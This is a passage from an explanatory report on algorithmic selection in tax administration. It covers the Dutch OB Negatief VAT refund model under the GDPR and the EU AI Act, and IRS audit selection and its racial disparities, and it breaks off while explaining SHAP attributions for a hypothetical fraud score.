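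The Act may also not cover some of the worst benefit systems of the past. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes MiDAS and Robodebt fairly well.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system on the list and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so an agency can't avoid the duty by having an official sign off on each case. The right would be very useful to the grocer, but it does not cover ordinary tax audits. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and EU or national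 law can restrict it.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Someone who asks for an explanation before then can argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and the agency can answer that no system on that list is legally high-risk yet.

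Public authorities have longer to make the systems they already use comply with the AI Act, until 2 August 2030 according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. If an older model flags a parent's benefit application in 2028, the parent may therefore still have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

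## The Dutch VAT refund model, where a flag leads only to a check

The AI Act leaves ordinary tax selection off its high-risk list, so the legal limits on it depend largely on whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Dutch officials, lawyers and judges have argued over this for several years. One of the systems at issue is OB Negatief, which picks VAT refund claims for a manual check. Being selected is not an accusation and does not set a tax bill, so disputes about the system concern only what a state owes people at the selection stage.

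### How the model picks a claim

The name is short for *omzetbelasting negatief*, or negative turnover tax. A business files a negative return when it has paid more VAT to its suppliers than it collected from customers, and it asks the state for the difference. Suppose the grocer installs a cold room for €60,000 plus €12,000 in VAT. In the same quarter, the shop collects €7,350 in VAT on sales and pays €4,000 in VAT on stock. It can claim €12,000 + €4,000 − €7,350 = €8,650.

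The Dutch tax authority receives about 2.6 million negative VAT returns, which claim refunds, each year, according to *Signal model office test OB (OBN)* in the government's Algorithm Register. It cannot check them all by hand and does not want to ask every business for invoices, so a model called OB Negatief scores the claims of small and medium-sized businesses. The model uses the figures in the return, payment data, company details and the results of earlier manual VAT checks.

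The system uses a statistical model and a set of fixed rules. Staff trained the model on past data, and its score combines the estimated probability that a return is wrong with the size of the possible correction. Experts wrote the rules, based on legislation and known risks, and a rule can send a return for a manual check. The model does not keep learning while in use. Staff evaluate it periodically and retrain it when they think it needs an update.

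Because the score includes the amount at stake, a high score need not mean that a return is probably wrong. Suppose the model multiplies the chance of an error by its size. A 10% chance of an €8,650 error gives the grocer a score of 865, while a business with a 50% chance of a €600 error scores 300. The grocer ranks higher despite being one-fifth as likely to have made a mistake, so an honest explanation of its score might be that the claim was large.

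If the system does not select a return, the software issues the refund decision automatically. If the system selects a return, an employee asks for supporting documents and decides whether the return is correct before any correction is made.

The public can read all this, far more than Dutch parents could learn about the childcare benefits model while it was in use. But the register entry doesn't include the algorithm's weights, cut-off or error rate, and its impact assessment field is blank. It states that the algorithm finds more incorrect returns and picks fewer correct ones than manual selection does, but gives no figures.

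### What the Court of Audit found

In an older comparison of two risk models, summarised by the tax publisher Nextens, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the VAT refund model helped the tax authority find 17% more errors. That is a useful gain, but the figure does not show how many honest businesses had to send in their invoices.

The other model selected individuals' income tax returns and worked less well. It gave inspectors no concrete indication of where the error might be, so they had to check the whole return by hand. Without that indication, an inspector cannot tell the taxpayer what looks wrong.

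The tax authority had good reason to rank returns in some way, because its systems produced about a million signals of possible errors a year and inspectors could look into only 350,000 of them. The Court of Audit put the extra revenue from the models at €60 million.

The Court of Audit also found that the models looked only for errors that cost the treasury money. If the grocer forgot to deduct €2,000 of the VAT on stock, the shop would claim €6,650 instead of €8,650, and the model would not select the return because of this mistake. The Court thought this was inconsistent with the tax authority's strategy for supervising taxpayers, and the state secretary for finance promised to change the models.

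### Switched off in January 2021

On 20 January 2021, the month the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority switched off OB Negatief and two other VAT models. It did so as a precaution because the models might not comply with the GDPR. One of the other two looked for carousel fraud, in which traders move goods between countries to reclaim VAT that nobody has paid. The second helped decide which applicants should get a VAT number.

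A week later, the tax authority decided to turn the models back on, according to written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Two state secretaries later explained why in the *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The tax authority had weighed privacy against its service to taxpayers and its supervision of them, and had accepted the remaining risks. It knew that the models lacked a data protection impact assessment and were not transparent enough.

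The state secretaries wrote this in March 2024 because the investigative site Follow the Money had reported that the tax authority was still breaking the law by using possibly discriminatory algorithms. More than three years after the restart, they promised that OB Negatief would get its impact assessment and that all three models would be added to the algorithm register.

If the tax authority had turned the model off, it would have had to pay more of the 2.6 million claims a year without checking them, or make honest businesses wait while staff chose returns some other way. But managers normally accept risks to their own organisation, whereas the risk of unfair selection fell on businesses that had no say in the decision. An impact assessment would have required the tax authority to examine that risk from the businesses' side.

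### Is choosing a return already a decision?

Dutch law exempts many automated decisions by public bodies from Article 22, such as those needed to carry out a legal duty, but it does not exempt decisions based on profiling. So if selecting a return is a profiling decision with significant effects, the tax authority needs a specific statute to authorise it.

The finance ministry asked Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts as state advocate, about this. The firm's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) lists ten sample criteria that the tax and benefits authorities had sent it. Most are ordinary, such as high deductions compared with income or a first claim for mortgage interest. One combines past corrections, payment behaviour, fines, a post office box address and many people registered at one address. Many registrations at one address may point to fraud, but they also occur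 when migrant workers share a crowded house.

The firm also described a second round of selection. When the first round selects more returns than staff can handle, software narrows the list, taking into account the backlog and the available staff. Two people could therefore file identical returns and receive different treatment because one filed in a busy month.

Profiling is automatic processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone. Pels Rijcken read this broadly, to include the use of data about people's finances, such as income and deductions, and about their conduct. The firm cited an Amsterdam appeal ruling that Uber profiled its drivers when its software flagged those with repeated cancelled trips. On this reading, most of the ten criteria involve profiling, so the legality of the whole practice depends on how seriously selection affects people.

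The ministry then consulted the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which addressed that question in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) and agreed that profiling is a broad term. Selecting returns above a certain amount because large amounts tend to carry more risk is profiling, but applying a tax rate that starts at the same amount is not. A system that marks 1% of returns as risky has also profiled the other 99%. The authority read "decision" broadly too, as any choice by a system that has consequences for someone.

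It judged the significance of a selection by its consequences. Extra time or effort for a light, regular and expected check does not normally affect a person significantly, and neither does a greater chance that officials will find a real mistake. Selection can be significant if it makes serious consequences more likely, or if its effects last a long time, recur or carry over into other settings. The test is whether this kind of decision can have such effects, even if a particular person was only mildly affected.

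| What happens to the return | Data protection authority's view |
|---|---|
| The software does not select it and sets the tax automatically | Lawful without a special statute, because the amount comes from the tax rules and the profile does not affect it |
| The software selects it and an official checks it before deciding | Article 22 does not in principle apply to the resulting assessment |
| The software selects it and automatically stores or shares the result for other uses | Likely to be a significant effect, which needs its own statute |

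This view came with conditions. The official must know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. The tax authority must also state in that decision that it used automated risk selection in preparing it. The grocer would then learn that software was used, but not that the size of the claim was the reason for the selection.

The data protection authority's reading is more workable, since hardly anyone would say that a single request for a receipt seriously affects them. But the authority's example was a tax return that leads to an assessment, and a refund claim puts more pressure on the taxpayer because the state is holding the money. If the grocer needs the €8,650 to pay for the cold room, a two-week check may be a nuisance, but the delay may become a crisis if the check takes three months.

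A business could also face the same check repeatedly, because OB Negatief uses the results of earlier manual checks and a correction one year might raise the score the next. Reviewing one return at a time would not reveal this pattern. The data protection authority wanted the tax authority to prevent such repeated effects by changing the selection rules or its policy on checks.

### More than 100 selection tools

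The data protection authority had not investigated any system for its 2024 advice. In March 2025 it asked the tax authority for information about every automated selection tool it used, and published what it learned in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The tax authority was using more than 100 such tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Nearly three-quarters belonged to the departments for small businesses and individuals.

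For 40% of the tools, the criteria came from "general experience", and for almost 15% nobody had recorded their source. Less than 10% had criteria that came from statistical analysis. The data protection authority did not accept experience as an objective justification, so more than half of the tools lacked an adequate one. More than 20% used protected characteristics such as age, marital status, sex or nationality, though some of these can matter for tax, for example when a tax credit has an age limit.

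Staff had carried out impact assessments for fewer than 10% of the tools and had tested very few for bias. The tax authority said that more than three-quarters of the tools involved a human before any decision, while almost 15% did not. The data protection authority replied that the tax authority still had to find out whether the human involvement was meaningful.

Few of the tools used machine learning, so someone could presumably have read out the rules for most of them. But the tax authority often could not show why it had chosen those rules, and explaining how a rule works does not give the reason for choosing it.

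The data protection authority demanded a plan by 1 December 2025 for checking all the tools against the law. It left out how to inform taxpayers because the job was already so large, but it required the tax authority to document the logic of each tool. Without those records, nobody could later give a taxpayer a meaningful explanation.

The plan arrived on time. Teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise would examine each rule, the tool as a whole and the process around it. They would finish examining the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026, and repairs would follow. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), dated 23 February, called the plan a "solid basis" but said that success depended on carrying it out. Delay could lead to heavier enforcement.

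The two authorities still disagreed about the human check. The tax authority's definition relied mainly on whether an official could judge that a selection was correct. In *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the data protection authority said the official also needs training, all the relevant data and the power to change the outcome, and must understand at least in outline how the tool selected the return. The income tax model in the Court of Audit's comparison would have made that understanding difficult.

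The tax authority was also considering whether its privacy statement and the algorithm register together gave taxpayers enough information. It would keep its current practice until it had a new guideline. The data protection authority planned to start its own transparency project in the second half of 2026.

A register entry is the same for everyone, so it cannot give the grocer the kind of individual explanation that the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But the right to such an explanation is clearest for solely automated decisions. By having an official check each selected return, the tax authority makes its selection easier to defend under Article 22 and weakens the taxpayer's best claim to an explanation of the score.

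Testing a tool for bias can require sensitive data. To discover that it picks 8% of honest business owners born abroad and 4% of the others, someone has to know where the owners were born. The data protection authority agreed that the tax authority could temporarily use sensitive data it already lawfully held for such tests, if strictly necessary, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*. The tax authority may not correct a bias simply by adding the sensitive characteristic to the tool as a weighted factor. The data protection authority also warned that correcting bias can make a tool less accurate.

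On 11 November 2026, seven weeks before the first deadline, the newspaper Trouw reported in a headline that the tax authority had examined only 3 of 100 algorithms (carried in Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht*, 2026). The deadline covers only the highest-risk tools, so the other 97 are not all due by then, but much work remains for the final weeks.

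### The businesses that challenged OB Negatief

Taxpayers had meanwhile challenged the model in court. The Hague District Court held that the tax authority may use OB Negatief to select businesses for audit, according to Drimble's *Algoritmische selectie door de fiscus door de rechterlijke toets* (2026). The court found that the model complied with the GDPR and included a human check, and it saw no evidence of discrimination.

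The case concerned the VAT of X BV, a private limited company, for 2018 to 2022. According to the tax news site VATupdate, the court upheld the additional assessments, the interest and the penalties. The corrections to the company's turnover rested on its audit files, and the inspector had proved gross negligence. The model's score was therefore not needed as evidence of the tax owed or of the company's fault. In Michigan, by contrast, the finding of fraud came from the software itself.

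According to VATupdate, the taxpayer complained of unlawful selection, breaches of privacy law and a lack of transparency. The complaints extended beyond the algorithm to an improper entry during a home visit and an investigation that continued after the business was dissolved. The judges rejected all of them.

VATupdate reports the broadest argument, made by a bookkeeping firm that claimed selection by algorithm made the entire audit unlawful. The tax authority answered that OB Negatief only preselects cases for human review, uses regular business data and complies with privacy and discrimination law. The court sided with the tax authority and upheld large assessments and penalties.

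These outcomes fit the Dutch Supreme Court's 2021 rule that an improper selection cancels a correct tax bill only in exceptional cases, such as discrimination. If an unexplained score were enough to cancel the bill, a business that kept poor books would escape tax it owed.

The finding on discrimination is less reassuring because the tax authority had tested very few of its selection tools for bias by 2025, and without such tests a court is unlikely to have evidence of discrimination. According to the algorithm register, the tax authority checks OB Negatief against discrimination law, and the model processes no special personal data, such as ethnic origin. Excluding that data rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but ordinary business data can still act as a proxy for origin, as the combination of age and citizen service number did in the childcare model.

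X BV was also poorly placed to rely on the GDPR because it is a company. A sole trader whose refund the tax authority had delayed several times would have a stronger case, and a correct final assessment would not repair the harm they were complaining about.

### Notice before a reassessment

Dutch taxpayers have a firmer right once the inspector intends to demand more VAT. The tax law firm Jaeger (2025) explains that, under the Supreme Court's interpretation of the European rights of defence, the inspector must tell the taxpayer the grounds for a reassessment before imposing it, and must explicitly invite the taxpayer to respond in good time beforehand.

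This applies even when the idea of a reassessment arises during an audit and the taxpayer already knows the facts and the reason for the audit. Suppose the tax authority has paid the grocer's refund, and an auditor later suspects that €5,000 of the VAT was for a new kitchen in the owner's flat. Even if the auditor and the owner have already discussed the kitchen, the inspector must announce the intended reassessment and ask for the owner's response.

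The inspector can announce a reassessment before finishing the audit, but the announcement must then explain why the tax authority wants to reassess already and for how much. The owner can respond with the installer's invoice, which might show that the €5,000 was spent on shelving in the shop. This explanation is more useful to the owner than the risk score because it gives the reason for the bill.

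None of this requires the inspector to explain why OB Negatief selected the return. The data protection authority wants the final decision to mention that the return was selected automatically, but the Supreme Court's requirements concern the basis for the reassessment.

If the inspector skips the announcement, a court can annul the reassessment in whole or in part. Under EU case law the taxpayer must show that the procedure could have ended differently if the inspector had listened, so someone with nothing new to say cannot get the reassessment annulled on this ground. Letselschade Magazine's *Schending verdedigingsbeginsel basis voor vergoeding integrale proceskosten* (2026), which discusses a Hague appeal case over a €20,000 VAT reassessment for 2018, points out that the inspector can impose a second reassessment after an annulment if the legal time limit has not expired. The taxpayer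 then has to pay for a second round of proceedings, and the commentary argues that courts should take the original breach into account when they award costs.

### What reaches the judge

A taxpayer who appeals depends on the tax authority for much of the evidence about how it chose the return. Article 8:42 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires the authority to send the court the documents relating to the case. Article 8:29 lets the authority ask to keep some of them, or parts of them, secret.

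The judges who decide on secrecy can refuse an inspector's request. In a case before the appeal court Gerechtshof Arnhem-Leeuwarden (2023), the inspector asked to keep several documents fully or partly secret. A separate chamber of the court allowed the inspector to black out parts of the minutes of two sets of meetings, one of which dealt with selection, and rejected the rest of the request. The inspector complied. A taxpayer can therefore get access to much of the file and still not see how officials discussed whom to select.

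This procedure works only for documents that the court knows about. A review in January 2026 searched published judgments for tax cases in which the duty to hand over documents had come up. The search returned 296 rulings by district and appeal courts. The reviewers removed cases about customs, local taxes and benefits, then read the remaining 138 to see whether the tax authority's duty under Article 8:42 had been in dispute.

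The 138 rulings are therefore cases to examine, not a count of cases in which evidence was withheld. The search could not find appeals in which nobody noticed that a document was missing. Records of how a model selected a return could easily go missing unnoticed, since a taxpayer who received only a request for invoices may not know that there was a score to ask for.

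## Audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service

A statute lets the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keep its audit selection standards secret, whereas the Dutch tax authority publishes an outline of its VAT refund model. Audited taxpayers have no general right to learn why the IRS selected them. Much of what outsiders know about IRS selection comes from government auditors and from researchers who gained access to 148 million tax returns. The researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers roughly three to five times as often as other taxpayers, although it had no data on anyone's race.

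### How the IRS chooses returns

The best-known system is the DIF (discriminant function) score, which the IRS has used for more than fifty years. Its formula weights the items on a return to separate, as well as possible, returns that an audit would change from those it wouldn't. The weights come from research audits, in which examiners check randomly chosen returns almost line by line. IRS staff read the highest-scoring returns, choose some to audit and mark the items to question. The IRS doesn't publish the formula.

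Returns that claim refundable credits mostly go through another system. The largest such credit is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. If the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the IRS pays the difference. To claim a child, the taxpayer must be closely related to the child and live with them for more than half the year.

In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the IRS checks these claims. A program called the Dependent Database compares each return with a register of custody and child support orders and with Social Security records that link children to their birth parents. Its rules flag returns that conflict with these records or look suspicious in other ways. A second model scores the flagged returns, and the software selects them from the highest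 score down until it reaches the planned number of audits.

From 2009 until 2024, that second model used 44 rules to predict whether an audit would change a return. Each rule had a confidence value, and a return's score depended on the total value of the rules it triggered and how many it triggered. GAO noticed that a return could trigger all the same rules as another, plus more, and still get a lower score. For example, if the score were a simple average, a return that triggered rules worth 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.85, but one that also triggered a rule worth 0.4 would score 0.70. The model could therefore rank returns in an order that made little sense, even though anyone with access could read its rules.

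In 2024 the IRS replaced this model with a machine-learning one, which had picked largely different returns in a pilot. The change was part of a wider expansion in the agency's use of AI, from 10 reported uses in 2022 to 126 active uses in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Forty-three of the 126 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of them, the software produces a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit. The Dependent Database skips that step, so people who claim credits for low earners are among the least likely to have an official look at their return before the audit begins.

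### Counting silence as an error

The IRS judges its audit selection mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return as it was. It treats a low rate as a sign of fairness, because a low rate suggests that auditors are leaving honest people alone. But the IRS conducts Dependent Database audits by mail, and if the taxpayer doesn't reply, it disallows the credit and counts the case as a change. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of these audits were counted as changes because the taxpayer didn't reply.

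Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns of each of two types. Among the first type, 10 people prove their claims, 75 are wrong and 15 never reply. Among the second, 10 prove their claims, 30 are wrong and 60 never reply. The no-change rate is 10% for both types, but among people who reply, it is 12% for the first and 25% for the second. The IRS uses past results to plan future audits, so it could keep choosing the second type of return because the people who file it tend not to reply.

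IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply to audits. Officials told GAO that earlier studies had not found many eligible people among those who didn't reply, and that counting non-replies as errors overstated errors by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others. They accepted that some people who didn't reply were probably eligible. Michigan's MiDAS also treated a failure to reply as guilt, but the IRS also uses these cases to help decide whom to audit next.

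GAO found other weaknesses. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the custody register was too unreliable to justify denying a credit without an audit. It still used the register to choose people for audits that freeze the credit part of their refund, arguing that the data were a strong indicator of risk. Using the register for selection but not for denial is sound when selection leads only to questions, but the case for it is much weaker when a family goes without the money until the audit ends.

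The IRS agreed to all six recommendations in GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), including one to calculate the no-change rate without the silent cases. All six were still listed as open in July 2026, although the progress notes dated from January 2025.

### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, first had to estimate each taxpayer's race from their first name, surname and the small census area they lived in. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, and one taxpayer has a first name that is three times as common among Black people as among others and a surname that is twice as common. Suppose also that Black people are four times as likely as others to live in that taxpayer's area. The starting odds of 12 to 88 are then multiplied by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, which gives 288 to 88, or a 77% probability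 that the taxpayer is Black. This treats the three clues as independent once race is known, which probably isn't quite true.

The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method counts the person above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. For tax year 2014, it gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers who have the same estimated probability of being Black. The second method fits a straight line relating the audit rate to that probability, and it gave a gap of 1.34 points. This estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, those with higher probabilities face more audits for some other reason, such as poverty.

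The team tested both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where people state their own race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Voter records from six other states and tax data from four other years gave similar results.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than other taxpayers, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. But this explained only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates in the team's main breakdown. Most of the gap came from differences among EITC claimants. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

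### Which choices produced the gap

The software had no field for race, so Elzayn and colleagues examined whether the racial disparity in audits came from what the IRS was trying to detect. Using nearly 72,000 random audits, which show errors even in returns the IRS would not normally have chosen, they simulated different ways to select the same share of EITC returns for audit.

| How the simulation ranked returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
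|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, for comparison | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By true overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Whether Black claimants were selected for audit more or less often than other claimants depended on what the model was built to predict. Suppose a contractor hides $70,000 of income, which leaves $15,000 in tax unpaid and brings in an undeserved $3,000 credit, while an aunt wrongly claims a $5,000 credit for a nephew who lives elsewhere. A model that predicts credit overclaims ranks the aunt first, but one that predicts all unpaid tax ranks the contractor first. In the random audits, Black claimants had more errors about children, and the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately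 not Black. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates among Black claimants partly explain the errors about children, because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child.

Audits of claims about children are also cheap. An EITC audit cost the IRS about $23 on average, compared with $370 if the return showed substantial business income. Looking for total unpaid tax would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold, but the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to do fewer EITC audits.

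Prediction errors widened the gap. Even a perfect detector of credit overclaims would have audited Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than other claimants, but the actual gap was 1.96 points. One likely reason is missing data. Birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack information about the father, which makes a real father appear to have no tie to the child.

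The researchers found no evidence that the racial gap came from predicting the size of a credit overclaim instead of its likelihood. However, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* that predicting the size shifted audits towards people with high incomes.

The IRS barred the team from publishing details of its real selection process, so the simulations stand in for it. They are persuasive because the simulated model that looked for credit overclaims produced almost the same gap as the IRS did.

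Explanations given to individual taxpayers would not have revealed this racial pattern. If an unmarried father lives with his son but the birth certificate names no father, a truthful explanation would be that the IRS has no record linking him to the child. This would help him by prompting him to send proof of paternity and school records. But Black and white fathers with the same gap in their records would get the same explanation, and neither could tell from it that such gaps are more common among Black families. Researchers found the pattern only by adding race estimates to millions of returns.

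### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate that the agency did not consider race when selecting returns to audit and was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In September the IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce the number of mail audits about the EITC and some other credits.

The IRS also changed how its software selects returns, after finding that the algorithm selected Black taxpayers more often even when underlying risk was the same. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes a new risk score, an adjustment to how the IRS used information about where children live, and work to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers. The subcommittee could not yet tell whether these changes would fix the disparity.

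The Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (2025), confirmed that the IRS had cut mail audits and increased outreach. Cutting audits reduces the number of people affected but does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved its audit rates for Black and other EITC claimants, to 1.50% and 0.52% respectively, Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to be audited.

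Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had closed the Treasury's Equity Hub and that its order ending diversity programs had probably stalled the IRS's effort to fix racial bias in audit selection. In March 2025 the IRS suspended central reviews of its AI systems and left oversight to the units that used them. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. A new policy in February 2026 brought back expert review, but only for uses that the IRS classes as high-impact.

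That policy depends on the IRS knowing which systems it has. GAO found that the internal list omitted several AI tools for building criminal cases. It also found that one entry covered a model built to select research audits, which two other units were now using to select ordinary audits. The public sees even less, because the IRS could leave 65 of the 126 uses off its published list as sensitive or exempt research.

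The IRS now plans to use more AI with fewer auditors. It has lost nearly a third of its audit staff (Money, 2026) and opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than the year before (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Officials warned GAO that fewer audits would mean less data for training and updating the models. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still urged the IRS to evaluate how well its models select people with high incomes.

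### What a taxpayer can demand

In 1981, after two researchers, Susan and Philip Long, had used freedom of information law to seek data from the IRS's research audits, Congress let the agency withhold its audit selection standards, and the data behind them, if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. A 1998 law requires the IRS to explain its selection criteria in simple terms, but only in general. The resulting leaflet lists a computer program, a news report and a tip as possible reasons for an audit, but doesn't identify which applied to a particular taxpayer.

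If an audit ends with a demand for more tax, the IRS sends a notice of deficiency. The notice must describe the basis for the tax, but a poor description doesn't invalidate the notice. In *QinetiQ v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld a notice that a company had challenged for lacking a reasoned explanation.

A taxpayer who receives a notice of deficiency usually has 90 days to ask the US Tax Court to review it, and doesn't have to pay first. In *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), taxpayers claimed that the IRS had singled them out for discriminatory reasons. The Tax Court held that it generally will not examine the IRS's motives, procedures or evidence in issuing a notice. It reasoned that what happened inside the IRS doesn't matter because the court decides the tax afresh, on the evidence at trial.

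This partly helps the father with the missing birth record. The IRS can't win by telling the judge that he had a high score, and he can win without knowing why the software chose him if he brings school and medical records showing that his son lived with him. But a hearing about his tax won't reveal whether the selection was discriminatory, and it comes after the IRS has frozen the refund. *Mathews v. Eldridge* can allow a full hearing to come later, though a family that budgeted around the refund has a stronger claim to a quick hearing than Eldridge had.

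Courts make narrow exceptions to *Greenberg's Express*. They may look behind the notice if there is substantial evidence of unconstitutional conduct. When the IRS alleges unreported income, many courts also require some evidence connecting the taxpayer to that income, and a risk score alone would hardly be enough.

The racial gap probably doesn't violate the Constitution. Blank and Osofsky explain in *Democratic Accountability and Tax Enforcement* that equal protection does not prohibit a policy merely because it burdens one race more. A taxpayer would have to prove intentional discrimination, and courts tend to defer to agencies' enforcement choices. An American with only the study's statistics would very likely get no remedy, whereas a taxpayer in the Netherlands who proves selection by nationality may get a tax bill cancelled even if it is correct.

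### Penalties that no supervisor has to approve

In 1998 Congress separately required an examiner's immediate supervisor to approve most penalties in writing, because it was worried that examiners were using them as bargaining chips. It exempted certain routine penalties, such as those for filing late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

The Tax Court applied the exemption in *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), holding that no supervisor had to approve a 20% penalty because IRS software had calculated it automatically. A couple had claimed a frivolous deduction, and the software had proposed the extra tax and the penalty without an examiner's involvement. The penalty applies when someone understates their tax by more than a threshold, usually the larger of $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. A person who owes $10,000 but reports $4,000 has understated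 their tax by $6,000, so the penalty is $1,200.

Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 limit the exemption. If the taxpayer challenges the proposed penalty or the tax behind it, and an IRS employee considers the reply before the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, the penalty no longer counts as automatic. The regulations let the supervisor approve the penalty at any time before that notice. Appeals courts had disagreed about the deadline for approval, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the regulations may not settle the disagreement.

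People who reply can therefore gain a supervisor's review, but those who never see the letter don't get one, even though they may have a good defence. The law excuses many understatements if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, which arithmetic can't establish. The exemption is easier to defend for a formula like the one in *Walquist* than for a model that estimated whether someone had been careless or dishonest. Treating that estimate as a calculation would remove the supervisor from the cases that most need judgment.

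### Which disclosures would help an evader?

The IRS defends secrecy mainly by arguing that people who know how it selects returns can avoid selection. Blank and Osofsky reply that secrecy is not clearly essential, because publicity about enforcement can also persuade people to pay. They want the IRS to publish an annual plan of its priorities, more of the factors behind audits of individual returns, and statistics on how enforcement affects different groups. They would still allow secrecy where disclosure would probably reduce compliance. The strength of the IRS's argument therefore depends on what information the IRS would disclose.

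Publishing the goals of audit selection would help tax evaders slightly. A contractor who hides income, for example, might feel safer after learning that EITC audits focus on errors in claims about children. But official documents had already disclosed that goal, and without them the public could hardly have debated whether it was the right one.

Disclosing the types of data the IRS has can improve compliance. IRS studies find that people misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that third parties rarely report. Nearly everyone knows that the IRS sees their wages, which is part of why they report them accurately. Disclosing what the IRS can't see would help evaders more, although people paid in cash probably already know that it can't see that income.

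Publishing error rates needs more care, because a detailed table of the frauds that the model misses would show people where to cheat. But an evader gains almost nothing from learning audit rates by race, or that a quarter of the people who answered a certain kind of audit letter had done nothing wrong.

The case for secrecy is clearest for exact thresholds, since the grocer's dishonest neighbour needed only the 10% cut-off to work out how much cash to declare. The IRS can keep thresholds from the public and still let outsiders check them. GAO, for example, examined the 44 scoring rules and publicly reported a flaw in how they worked without disclosing the rules.

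The father needs to know that the IRS has no record linking him to his son. Telling him would do little to help people make false claims, since those who claim someone else's child already know that the records won't support them.

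## How explanation methods work on a fraud score

An official could tell the father about his missing birth record in one sentence. A learned model may combine dozens of facts into a single score, so someone has to work out which of them mattered before explaining the score. Several methods do this after the model has produced the score, and they can give different answers about the same taxpayer even when the software makes no mistake.

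A hypothetical self-employed builder reports €200,000 in sales. A model gives each return a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the tax authority flags any return that scores 0.50 or more. The model checks for two warning signs. Sign A is that payments to subcontractors exceed half of sales. Sign B is that the business shares its address with a company that closed while owing VAT.

| Signs on the return | Score |
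|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| High subcontractor costs (A) only | 0.30 |
| Shared address (B) only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The builder's return shows both signs, so it scores 0.70 and the authority flags it. On their own, the signs add 0.20 and 0.10, which would bring the score only to 0.40. The other 0.30 appears when the signs occur together, and the explanation methods differ in how they treat it.

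### SHAP divides the score among the inputs

SHAP is a feature attribution method, meaning it splits a score among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The software adds the inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the score, and averages the results over every possible order.

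The builder's two signs allow two orders:

- If the costs come first, they raise the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and the address then raises it by 0.40 to 0.70.
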